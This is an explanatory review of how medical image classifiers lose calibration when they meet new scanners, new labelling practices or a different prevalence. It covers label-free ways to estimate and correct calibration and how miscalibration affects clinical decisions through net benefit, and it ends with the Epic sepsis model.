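Researchers usually look at P(assigned label | image) rather than P(true state | image), because nobody observes the true state directly. But the probability of the assigned label can also change when a new scanner makes the same disease look different, since a radiologist may grade the images differently while following the same rules. Perturbation tests have this weakness too, because noise can change the labels if a hospital's labels come from doctors reading noisy X-rays.

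Ianatchkova combines three checks to tell these causes apart. The first is a classifier trained to guess which site an image came from, since a change in labelling alone should not make the images distinguishable. The second compares how often each label occurs at each site. The third is a disease model trained at each site and tested at the other. If site B grades more severely, a model from site A will tend to give B's images lower grades than B's doctors do, and a model from B will tend to give A's images higher grades than A's doctors do. Annotation shift produced this asymmetry in simulations and on osteoarthritis X-rays, and the errors differed from those caused by prevalence and acquisition shifts. The checks can make annotation shift plausible but cannot prove it, partly because a change in labelling and a change in the patients can offset each other.

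The electrocardiogram study shows how much a labelling rule can matter. The Boston records included a severity grade for aortic stenosis in only 11.5% of heart scans, and the model's developers had treated missing entries as negative. When Otabor and colleagues used valve measurements to fill the gaps, they found that 278 patients who would have counted as healthy had the condition, about one in eight of all cases.

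Experts can also disagree within one hospital, as the seven radiologists did over pneumonia. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, propose checking whether a classifier predicts that disagreement. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.5 to every X-ray in two sets. In the first set, every X-ray splits the experts evenly. In the second, the experts unanimously call half of the X-rays diseased and the other half healthy. With one randomly chosen expert's label per X-ray, both sets give the same point on a reliability diagram. But two experts would disagree on half of the X-rays in the first set and on none in the second. Perturbing the images would not distinguish the two sets, because each perturbed image would keep the original's single label.

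### The same slides on different scanners

The strongest argument for perturbations is that poor image quality occurs in clinics, and a test that changes only image quality isolates its effect. *The accuracy–utility gap* lists staining protocols, section thickness, scanner optics, colour calibration and image compression among the sources of variation in digital pathology. Analysts can imitate several of these in software.

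Researchers can also check the argument in pathology by scanning the same glass slide on several scanners. The patient, tissue and diagnosis stay fixed, as in a perturbation test, but the change in the image is real.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned 384 breast-cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners from three manufacturers. Using 14 frozen encoders, they trained classifiers on American slides to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers. AUC was largely stable across scanners, but for most pairs of scanners, the same slide tended to receive a systematically different probability. Two scanners of the same model gave almost identical probabilities.

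The curves plot the classifier's probabilities on one scanner against its probabilities on another, not against observed frequencies. But both scanners imaged the same patients, so the true number of cases is the same for each. If the average prediction differs between them, the classifier must be miscalibrated on at least one.

The size of the effect depended on the encoder. Thiringer and colleagues found that agreement between the classes predicted across the five scanners ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most consistent encoders, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, were not the best at separating the classes, so a hospital choosing by AUC would have picked a different one.

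Some of these real differences resemble standard perturbations. Thiringer and colleagues filtered blurred regions out of the training slides but not the test slides, because the amount the filter removed from some test slides varied substantially between scanners. In *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading*, a prostate cancer study, the model tended to over-diagnose on two scanners that produced darker images of the same slides and to under-diagnose on a third that produced lighter ones. Testing the model on existing images with altered brightness could have exposed this weakness before scans from these machines were available.

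Changing the scanner doesn't always affect a classifier's performance much. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection from colorectal cancer histology slides* compared two scanners on the same slides and found an AUC of 0.88 on both, with scores that differed by only 0.01 on average. The correlation between scores from the two scanners was 0.98 for MSIntuit, but 0.82 and 0.70 for two of the simpler models.

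Two other rescanning studies measured discrimination. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection* reports AUCs between 0.870 and 0.884 on three scanners. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, several encoders lost accuracy when the training and test scanners differed, while two others stayed consistent. Given Thiringer and colleagues' results, a stable AUC on a new scanner is weak evidence of stable calibration.

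Rescanning starts from finished slides, so it doesn't test differences in staining, sectioning or slide preparation, as Hou and Huang (2026) point out in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*. To test those, a laboratory would have to prepare new sections from the same tissue.

### Synthetic and real shifts side by side

Few studies directly compare calibration under artificial and real shifts. *Beyond Overconfidence* tested networks for everyday photographs on 19 types of corruption and two real-world shifts, but its shift tests on medical images used only corruptions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real shifts because findings from synthetic ones may not carry over. In two of their four medical tasks, the scanner, prevalence and population all changed together, so if the results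 there differed from synthetic ones, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

Slides like those from Stockholm would allow a cleaner comparison. An analyst could alter the images from one scanner to match the brightness, colour and sharpness of another, then compare the reliability diagram for the altered images with the one for the real rescans. Since the patients and labels would be identical, any difference between the diagrams would come from scanner details that the alteration failed to imitate.

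### Which failures a perturbation test can find

| Change at the new site | Can altering the pixels reveal the effect? | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| More noise or blur, different brightness | Yes, if the type and severity match | Images from the new equipment |
| New scanner or stain | Partly | Rescan the same slides, or restain the same tissue |
| Different prevalence | No | Reweight the test set |
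| Different patients or forms of disease | No | Labelled local patients |
| Different labelling rules | No | Have both sites label the same cases |

A failed perturbation test is more informative than a passed one. If ordinary blur makes a classifier overconfident, a hospital with blurred images has good reason to worry. A classifier that passes could still become miscalibrated under clinical changes that the analyst did not simulate.

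The cause of a shift also determines which correction is appropriate. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* proposes a method that assumes prevalence stays roughly the same, and advises against using it automatically when too little is known about the cause of the shift.

When a hospital expects both noisier images and a lower prevalence, the analyst should test the two together, because their effects don't simply add up. Suppose a source site has 50% prevalence and, on noisy copies of its images, only 60% of the patients with a predicted risk of 0.8 have the disease, a gap of 0.20. At a prevalence of 5%, the formula turns that 60% into 7%, and the gap becomes 0.73. This is less than the sum of the 0.20 gap and the 0.63 gap that lower prevalence alone would produce. To estimate the combined effect, the analyst can count each sick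 patient in the noisy test set 0.1 times and each healthy one 1.9 times, which gives a prevalence of 5%. The estimate still assumes that sick and healthy patients look the same at both sites apart from the noise, and for high predictions it depends heavily on the few healthy patients who received them.

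## Can calibration be estimated or repaired without labels from the new site?

A hospital that installs a new scanner has images from the first day but may wait months for confirmed diagnoses. Until then, it can see the classifier's predicted probabilities but can't check them against diagnoses. Several methods use the unlabelled images to estimate calibration error or correct the probabilities. All of them require some part of the relation between images and disease to be the same as at the source site.

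### What unlabelled images cannot show

Suppose a classifier gives every patient a disease probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. At the source site, half the patients are ill, and the classifier gives 0.8 to 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. Of 1,000 patients, 500 therefore receive 0.8, and 400 of these are ill. The other 500 receive 0.2, and 100 of these are ill, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

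At the new hospital, 320 of 1,000 patients receive 0.8 and 680 receive 0.2. At least three explanations fit these numbers.

| Explanation | Ill among the 320 given 0.8 | Ill among the 680 given 0.2 | ECE of disease probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More low-risk patients, but the same risk for the same image | 256 (80%) | 136 (20%) | 0 |
| Prevalence is 20%, but ill and healthy patients look the same as before | 160 (50%) | 40 (6%) | 0.192 |
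| Prevalence is still 50%, but the new scanner hides some of the disease | 250 (78%) | 250 (37%) | 0.120 |

The classifier's outputs are identical in all three cases, and data from more unlabelled patients would not change that. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) points out more generally that different joint changes in inputs and labels can produce the same inputs. The pixels contain more information than the outputs and might show that the scanner is new. But they don't show how many patients with a given image are ill, just as a lung scan did not show whether a COVID-19 patient had been vaccinated.

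*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) therefore calls the problem underspecified unless the analyst assumes a link between the two sites. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related impossibility result for conformal prediction sets and gives two examples of assumptions that avoid it. Under covariate shift, patients with the same image have the same risk at both sites, as in the first row. Under label shift, ill patients look the same at both sites, and so do healthy patients, as in the second row. Neither assumption holds in the third row.

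### Reweighting the source patients

If the analyst assumes covariate shift, the labelled source patients can stand in for the target patients once their mix is right. The method, importance weighting, gives each source patient the weight

w(x) = share of target patients with image x / share of source patients with image x.

In the earlier example of two groups that both receive a probability of 0.8, group A makes up 75% of these patients at the source and 25% at the target. Each patient in group A gets a weight of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and each patient in group B gets 0.75/0.25 = 3. Of 1,000 such patients at the source, 675 in group A and 125 in group B are ill. The weighted count is 675/3 + 125 × 3 = 600 out of 1,000, which matches the target rate of 0.6. This gives a calibration error of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 at the target, estimated without labels from that site.

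Real images don't come with group names, so an analyst can train a second classifier to distinguish source images from target images and turn its odds into weights. If the two sets are the same size and the second classifier gives an image a 75% chance of being from the target site, the weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it depends mostly on the patients with large weights. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example, the 1,000 labelled patients have an effective sample size of about 430. If group B made up only 1% of the source patients, its 10 members would each have a weight of 75, and the effective sample size would be about 18.

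Weighting source patients cannot help when the target has patients unlike any at the source. Suppose a fifth of the target patients given a prediction of 0.8 belong to a third group that the source site never saw, and the rest are a mix of A and B with a disease rate of 0.6. The overall rate could range from 0.48, if nobody in the new group is ill, to 0.68, if everyone is. The same problem arises when a new scanner changes every image. The second classifier can then recognise the site almost perfectly, which means that hardly any source image resembles a target image.

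An analyst could restore the overlap between the two sites by weighting patients on their predicted disease probability instead of the whole image. But this assumes that patients with the same predicted probability have the same disease rate at both sites, which is what the analyst wanted to check.

### Estimating calibration error after a change in prevalence

Under label shift, only the prevalence changes, so the analyst needs just one weight per class. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) derives a two-step estimate of calibration error from this assumption.

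The analyst first estimates the target prevalence. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the classifier gives 0.8 to 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. If the target prevalence is π, the share of target patients who receive 0.8 is 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π). The hospital observes a share of 0.32, so π is 0.2. The weight for the disease is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

The analyst then estimates the disease rate at each predicted probability p:

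estimated rate at p = disease weight × (share of source patients who are ill and receive p) / (share of target patients who receive p).

For p = 0.8, this is 0.4 × 0.40 / 0.32 = 0.50. For p = 0.2, it is 0.4 × 0.10 / 0.68 = 0.06. These match the second row of the table, and averaging the gaps gives the ECE of 0.192. Popordanoska and colleagues do the same with 15 equal-count bins and squared gaps.

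The first step works well only if the classifier separates the classes. With 1,000 target patients, the estimated prevalence of 20% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the classifier gave a score of 0.8 to 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the margin would be about 31 points, even if the source rates were known exactly. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* calls this problem weak identification, meaning that very different shifts produce inputs that are hard to tell apart in a sample of realistic size.

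Popordanoska and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the weights on everyday photographs. A refined version of the first step above worked best. Some other methods need a classifier that is already calibrated at the source. Supplying the true class ratios improved the estimates of calibration error, so a hospital that knows its prevalence from its own records should use that figure.

*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) uses the estimate to repair calibration. It tries different temperatures on the unlabelled target data and keeps the one with the lowest estimated calibration error. Averaged over several networks, the error was lower than with other methods or about equal to the best of them. But for the wildlife photographs and product reviews, they created the shift by resampling classes from test data that matched the source, so the label-shift assumption was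 true by design. These tests don't show how well the method would work if the scanner changed as well.

With two classes, temperature scaling also lacks the intercept needed to correct for a change in prevalence. In the example, the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 should be 0.50 and 0.06, but the temperature that minimizes the squared gaps is exactly 1, which changes nothing. The prevalence formula with the estimated weights corrects both completely. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows this kind of correction in a simulation where one class rises from 50% to 80%. The uncorrected reliability curve departs from the diagonal, while the corrected curve nearly matches it with either estimated or true weights.

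Prevalence can also keep changing, as in an epidemic. Jeong, An and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, study a classifier that adapts to a stream of unlabelled data. They use a second, calibrated classifier only to estimate the current class proportions.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another group of methods estimates accuracy instead of calibration. If a classifier is calibrated, its accuracy equals its mean confidence, which an analyst can compute without labels. Using mean confidence as the accuracy estimate assumes calibration, so the two always agree and comparing them cannot reveal miscalibration.

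*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that use labelled source data to estimate accuracy at the target site. Difference of confidences takes the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence from source to target. Average threshold confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target cases above the same threshold is the estimated target accuracy.

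The 1,000 chest X-rays from the noise example show how these differ. On the clean images, accuracy was 0.858 and mean confidence was 0.887. On the noisy images, mean confidence was 0.829.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.858 − (0.887 − 0.829) | 0.800 |
| Average threshold confidence | share of noisy X-rays with confidence above 0.742 | 0.737 |
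| True accuracy | | 0.655 |

The threshold of 0.742 assumes that confidences are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.8. All three accuracy estimates are too high because confidence fell much less than accuracy. Subtracting estimated accuracy from mean confidence gives an estimate of overall overconfidence, and ECE can't be smaller than the true overconfidence. With average threshold confidence, the estimate is 0.092, about half of the true 0.174.

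Flühmann and colleagues tested these methods on three public collections of chest X-rays, of 112,000 to 223,000 images each. They trained separate classifiers on each collection for fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, then tested every classifier on the other two collections. The estimated accuracy was off by 0.007 on average for new images from the same collection, and by about 0.05 for the other collections. With an error of that size, a hospital could still notice overconfidence of 0.3, but not a rise from 0.03 to 0.06.

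A clinician may also want to know what share of flagged patients are ill (the positive predictive value), which accuracy doesn't show. In the example where prevalence fell to 20%, mean confidence and accuracy are both still 0.8, so the accuracy estimate is exactly right. But mean confidence among the flagged patients is also 0.8, while only half of them are ill. Flühmann and colleagues found that estimates of the positive predictive value based on mean confidence were also very poor on real X-rays. They extended the two other methods to handle positive and negative predictions separately, and the extended version of average threshold confidence did best overall on the unfamiliar collections. Temperature scaling brought no clear improvement.

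Flühmann and colleagues then created two shifts to find out when the methods fail. In the first, they added white bars to the sides of X-rays, mostly those of patients with fluid around the lungs, so that the classifier learned to use the bars as a sign of disease. The bars agreed with the diagnosis in 80% of the training images. As the researchers raised the share of test images in which the bars and the diagnosis disagreed, accuracy fell. The estimates fell less, so they were too high for the patients on whom the classifier did worst.

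In the second, Flühmann and colleagues resampled the test set so that between 5% and 95% of patients had the disease, compared with 38% originally. All the methods gave good estimates near 38% and worse ones as prevalence moved away from it in either direction. The extended versions estimated positive predictive value best, but were worse than the simple ones for measures that don't depend on prevalence, such as sensitivity. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend using these estimates alongside methods that detect a shift and identify its type. This means the hospital has to know the type of shift before it can trust the estimate, and unlabelled data may not be enough to identify it.

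An accuracy estimate can also be used to repair calibration. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) adjusts confidence until it matches the estimated accuracy at the new site, and reports significantly better results than importance weighting on several standard datasets. But the repair can be no better than the estimate. For the noisy X-rays, lowering mean confidence to 0.737 would leave it 0.082 above the true accuracy.

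### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling divides the raw outputs z by a number T before the softmax:

probabilities = softmax(z / T).

The developer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest average log score on labelled validation data. In the earlier example, a two-class network's raw output of 3.0 and a temperature of 1.5 gave a confidence of 0.88. That temperature is best if the network correctly classifies 88 of every 100 validation images with this output. Dividing by T never changes which class has the highest output, so accuracy stays the same.

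Suppose that at a new hospital, half of the images with a raw output of 3.0 are sharp and half are noisy, and the network classifies 88% of the sharp ones and 60% of the noisy ones correctly. The source temperature gives them all a confidence of 0.88, but the noisy images would need a temperature of 7.4 to bring their confidence down to 0.60. Even with labels from the hospital, the best single temperature would be 2.9, which gives every image a confidence of 0.74. That matches the average accuracy but is 0.14 too low for the sharp images and 0.14 too high for the noisy ones. To do better, a correction has to use something other than the raw output, which is the same for both groups.

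### Fitting the correction on perturbed images

A simpler idea is to fit the usual correction on degraded images. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2021), Tomani, Gruber and colleagues added random noise to the validation images before fitting. They chose ten noise levels that lowered accuracy in even steps from its normal value to chance, and gave each image a random level. They then tested the corrections on everyday photographs altered in ways not used in the fitting, such as rotation, blur and fog. The table gives the average ECE for four of their eleven networks.

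| | Temperature, clean fit | Temperature, perturbed fit | Isotonic, clean fit | Isotonic, perturbed fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |

Perturbed fitting lowered the ECE of isotonic regression for all eleven networks. It lowered the ECE of temperature scaling for nine, but doubled it for VGG19 on ImageNet. On clean images, calibration with a temperature fitted on perturbed images was about as bad as with no correction, while isotonic regression stayed well calibrated. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues suggest that a single temperature can't suit both clean and badly damaged images, whereas isotonic regression can lower some confidences a lot and others hardly at all.

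Perturbed fitting also helped with photographs of familiar objects from unusual angles and against new backgrounds. But it helps only if the noise lowers confidence and accuracy in roughly the way the real shift does. In 2023, Tomani and colleagues themselves criticised the approach for making a strong assumption about the shift. Like a perturbation test, it can't account for changes in prevalence or labels at a new hospital, because noise changes neither.

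### Corrections that depend on the image

Density-aware calibration, the image-dependent correction that Tomani and colleagues tested on corrupted photographs, replaces the fixed temperature with one for each image:

T(x) = w₀ + w₁d₁(x) + … + w_L d_L(x).

Here d₁(x) is the distance between the image's features in the first layer and those of a nearby training image (for example, the 50th closest), and likewise for the other layers. The developer fits the weights w₁ to w_L on clean validation images and keeps them non-negative, so a larger distance can never raise an image's confidence. With one layer, w₀ = 1 and w₁ = 2, a typical image at a distance of 0.25 gets a temperature of 1.5, and a noisy one at a distance of 1.0 gets 3.0. If both have a raw output of 3.0, their confidences are 0.88 and 0.73.

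On corrupted everyday photographs, adding this step to other corrections lowered the average ECE by roughly 5 to 40%, with little change on clean images. The fitted weights were largest for a few layers, and never for the last one, the only layer that ordinary temperature scaling uses. The method assumes that the images the classifier gets wrong are the unusual ones. If a hospital's patients look like those at the source but fewer of them are ill, the distances and the probabilities stay the same.

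Test-time augmentation uses altered copies of each new image. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (*Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, 2023) made four copies with small random changes in rotation, zoom, brightness and shape, averaged the raw outputs for the original and the copies, then applied a correction fitted in the usual way. If the outputs for the copies differ in sign, the average moves towards zero and confidence falls.

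Hekler and colleagues trained nine networks to tell melanomas from moles on images from Queensland, Vienna and Barcelona, and tested them on images from New York and Sydney. The Brier score and log score improved at both new sites. On held-out images from the original sites, the Brier score also improved, but the ECE after temperature scaling rose slightly, from 2.7% to 3.3%. Accuracy on those images rose from 85.1% to 86.9%, so at least part of the improvement in Brier score probably came from better predictions rather than better calibration. They give no ECE for New York or Sydney, so it's unclear how much calibration improved there.

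Their results for one network on the 830 New York images show how much error remained.

| | Predictions with confidence above 0.80 | Accuracy of these | Predictions with confidence above 0.95 | Accuracy of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 760 | 72.6% | 666 | 74.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 540 | 75.2% | 130 | 83.8% |
| With augmentation | 540 | 78.7% | 119 | 85.7% |

Augmentation made the accepted predictions more accurate without sending more cases to a dermatologist at the 0.80 threshold. But predictions with confidence above 0.95 were still right only 85.7% of the time. 74% of the New York lesions were moles, so the uncorrected network's most confident predictions were about as accurate as calling every lesion benign.

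Ensembles, which did best in Ovadia and colleagues' corruption tests, also adjust confidence case by case. Suppose five networks all give a clean X-ray a 0.95 probability of pneumonia. On a noisy copy, three give 0.9 and two give 0.2, so the average falls to 0.62. The disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence without any separate signal that the image is noisy. This doesn't help when the networks share an error. If all five learned to treat white bars as a sign of disease, they will make the same wrong prediction.

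### A comparison on real shifts

Most of these methods were first shown to work on artificially corrupted photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues compared many of them on real shifts in eight tasks. Four were medical: breast density on mammograms from different scanners, disease on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, diabetic retinopathy in three countries, and tumours on lymph-node slides with different stains. The other four covered wildlife photographs, everyday objects and drawings. The researchers trained 420 models, using five training methods, six network designs trained from scratch and four or five pretrained foundation models per task. They did not test perturbed fitting or test-time augmentation.

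Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, which had nothing to do with the task, to the clean calibration set and assigned every class equal probability for these images. Surprisingly, for single models, corrections fitted this way had the lowest calibration error under shift on all eight tasks. A set of textures about 10% as large as the calibration set generally gave a good balance between calibration on clean data and on shifted data. The idea came from a more elaborate correction designed for shifts, but simpler corrections did as well when fitted with the same textures, and temperature scaling was the most consistent.

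A single temperature applies equally to textures, images from a new scanner and all other images, so adding textures can help only by changing the temperature for every image. For example, suppose the network gets 88 of 100 validation images with a raw output of 3.0 right. If 10 textures with the same output are added, each counted as half right, the fitted confidence falls from 0.88 to (88 + 5)/110 = 0.845, and the temperature rises from 1.5 to about 1.8. This makes every prediction a little less confident, which helps if accuracy falls at the new site but makes the classifier underconfident if it doesn't.

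Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off between calibration on shifted data and on clean data in five of the eight tasks, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and lymph-node slides. It was clearest for corrections fitted with textures. A hospital whose images closely resemble the developer's could therefore worsen its calibration by using a correction meant for shifted data.

Density-aware calibration improved calibration considerably on mammograms, did little on chest X-rays and, with some corrections, made calibration worse on lymph-node slides. It did much better on corrupted photographs, which is a good reason to distrust a correction that researchers have tested only on artificial noise.

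Training methods mattered mainly when nobody corrected the probabilities afterwards. Without correction, combining label smoothing with a penalty on overconfident outputs gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Once Roschewitz and colleagues applied a correction, no training method was consistently better than standard training.

Foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the correction used. A network of the same design was better calibrated when it started from pretrained weights. Size does not explain the foundation models' advantage, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones.

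Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated than their members. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging worked best under shift, while fitting one after averaging worked best on clean data. Textures often made ensembles worse on both clean and shifted images, probably because averaging already lowers confidence and the textures lower it further. The best overall results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, each with an ordinary temperature and no textures.

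### Later evidence

Later work gives developers no easy way to choose among these methods. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' tests, the ranking of corrections on clean medical images barely predicted their ranking at new sites.

Despite their advantage, foundation models can still be poorly calibrated at a new site, as the blood-cell encoders were. Sharma and Tapadiva trained only a last layer on top of each encoder, while Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned their models, which may explain part of the difference.

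In the same blood-cell study, using unlabelled target images removed only part of the calibration error, while fitting a temperature on labelled ones removed most of it. Temperature scaling needs few labels because it fits a single number. In Hekler and colleagues' skin study, cutting the validation set from 1,000 images to 100 barely changed the results of temperature scaling on the original sites. With 100 labelled images from a new site, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 0.05, which is precise enough to detect and reduce a calibration error of 0.3 but not to correct one of 0.03.

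## When does miscalibration change a clinical decision?

Whether a hospital needs to correct a calibration error of 0.03 depends on how its clinicians use the probabilities. Suppose they biopsy every lesion with a predicted disease probability of at least 0.10. Predicting 0.40 instead of 0.43 doesn't change the decision, but predicting 0.09 instead of 0.12 means the patient doesn't get a biopsy.

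### From harms to a decision threshold

Let p be a patient's probability of having a disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. "Treating" can mean any action, including a biopsy or a referral. It is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)H. The two are equal at the decision threshold t, where

t / (1 − t) = H / B.

If the benefit of finding a cancer (B) is four times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy (H), then H/B is 1/4 and the decision threshold t is 0.2. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, describe this as a clinician being willing to do at most five biopsies to find one cancer.

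Clinicians can reasonably disagree about how to weigh the harm of unnecessary surgery against the harm of undertreating a cancer. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* reports that clinicians from different countries gave risk thresholds from 5% to 40%. A clinician using the 5% threshold accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated, while one using 40% accepts 1.5. The same calibration error can therefore change decisions at one hospital but not at another with a different threshold.

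Net benefit uses the threshold to put true and false positives on one scale:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of treated patients who have the disease, FP the number of treated patients who don't, and N the number of all patients.

Suppose the treatment threshold t is 0.2 and 200 of 1,000 patients have a predicted probability of 0.3, so clinicians treat them. If 30% of these 200 patients have the disease, there are 60 true positives and 140 false positives, and treating them adds 0.060 − 0.140 × 0.25 = 0.025 to net benefit. This is equivalent to finding 25 more sick patients per 1,000 without treating anyone unnecessarily. If only 10% have the disease, treating them reduces net benefit by 0.025. The table gives two other cases, each with 200 patients.

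| Predicted probability | True rate | Net benefit of treating | Correct decision | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.025 | Treat | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.025 | Don't treat | 0.040 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.100 | Treat | 0.060 |
| 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.0025 | Don't treat | 0.004 |

The prediction of 0.90 has the largest calibration error but leads to the right decision, because the observed rate of 0.60 is also above the threshold. ECE gives this harmless error more weight than the error that led clinicians to treat 180 healthy people.

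Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives a formula that explains the pattern. If clinicians treat a share s of all patients, and a fraction r of those treated have the disease, then

net benefit = s × (r − t) / (1 − t).

The predicted probabilities affect only who receives treatment, so an error matters when the prediction and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold t. The harm grows with the distance between the true rate and t. A tiny error close to the threshold can change a decision, but the harm is then small, as the last row of the table shows. Serious harm requires an error large enough to move a prediction well across the threshold. Errors near the threshold still deserve the most attention, and *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* finds that net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration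 there.

A calibration error that is harmless for one decision can be harmful when clinicians use the same probability for another. If a surgeon operates without a biopsy whenever the predicted probability is at least 0.70, patients with a prediction of 0.90 but a true rate of 0.60 undergo operations they shouldn't. The net benefit of treating them is −0.067.

### When a model does worse than no model

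A hospital without a model can treat everyone or no one. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, and treating everyone has a net benefit of (prevalence − t)/(1 − t). Hoessly shows that a model beats treating no one exactly when the disease rate among flagged patients is above t, and beats treating everyone exactly when the rate among unflagged patients is below t.

A model can fail these tests even if it ranks patients usefully. Suppose the treatment threshold t is 0.2 and 300 of 1,000 patients are ill. A model predicts a risk of 0.1 for 600 patients, of whom 150 are ill, and 0.3 for the other 400, of whom 150 are also ill. The true rate in the lower group is 25%, so clinicians should treat these patients, but clinicians who follow the model don't. The model's net benefit is 0.0875, against 0.125 for treating everyone. Correcting the probabilities would lead clinicians to treat all 1,000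 patients, which would remove the harm but also make the model unnecessary for this decision.

Van Calster and Vickers simulated samples of 500,000 patients to find out when miscalibration causes harm. They distorted perfectly calibrated probabilities without changing the patients' ranking, then computed net benefit at different thresholds.

| Distortion | When the model could do worse than no model |
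|---|---|
| Risks too high | Worse than treating no one, at some thresholds above the prevalence |
| Risks too low | Worse than treating everyone, at some thresholds below the prevalence |
| Risks too extreme | Both of the above |
| Risks too close to the prevalence | Never |

Every distortion reduced net benefit, but by less when the model separated patients well or the threshold was near the prevalence. When predicted risks are too extreme, the calibration curve crosses the diagonal close to the prevalence. In one simulation with a prevalence of 20%, it crossed at 28%, so a clinician using a 28% threshold would have made the same decisions as with correct probabilities, even though nearly all the predicted probabilities were wrong.

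Van Calster and Vickers' clinical example concerns men with testicular cancer that has spread. After chemotherapy, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation doesn't help if only benign tissue is left. Van Calster and Vickers built a model for the probability of benign tissue from 150 patients in Norway and tested it on 315 in Indiana. Benign tissue was present in 52% of the Norwegian patients and 27% of the American ones. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope was 0.53, which means the predicted risks were much too extreme.

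At thresholds between 0.65 and 0.90, using the model was worse than operating on everyone. These thresholds probably matter most. A surgeon who considers leaving tumour behind four times as bad as an unnecessary operation would skip surgery only when the probability of benign tissue is at least 0.8. Recalibration removed the harm, but Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated and tested the model on the same patients, so that result is probably optimistic.

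Models already in use or proposed for use have failed in the same ways. NICE Framingham, which selected nearly twice as many men for treatment as QRISK2-2011, did worse than treating no one at thresholds of about 20% and above. Two prostate cancer models were tested on the same patients, 40.7% of whom had cancer. The Sunnybrook model underestimated risk and did worse than treating everyone at some thresholds below that prevalence. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial model overestimated risk and did worse than treating no one at some thresholds above it.

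In *Predicting kidney failure risk after acute kidney injury*, an existing equation underestimated the risk of kidney failure within five years. At every threshold up to 10%, it did worse than following up all patients in clinic. Refitting the same variables to local patients gave a higher net benefit but raised the AUC only from 0.701 to 0.715.

A model can outperform both treating everyone and treating no one and still be harmfully miscalibrated. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues) argues that miscalibration is harmful whenever correcting it would substantially raise net benefit. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients at a threshold of 0.2. Half of them have a true risk of 50%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 25% but a true risk of 10%. The disease rate among flagged patients is 30%, so the model beats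 treating no one, with a net benefit of 0.025. After recalibration, the second group would no longer be flagged, and the net benefit would rise to 0.0375.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100. Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. They found poor calibration and an AUC of only 0.63. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

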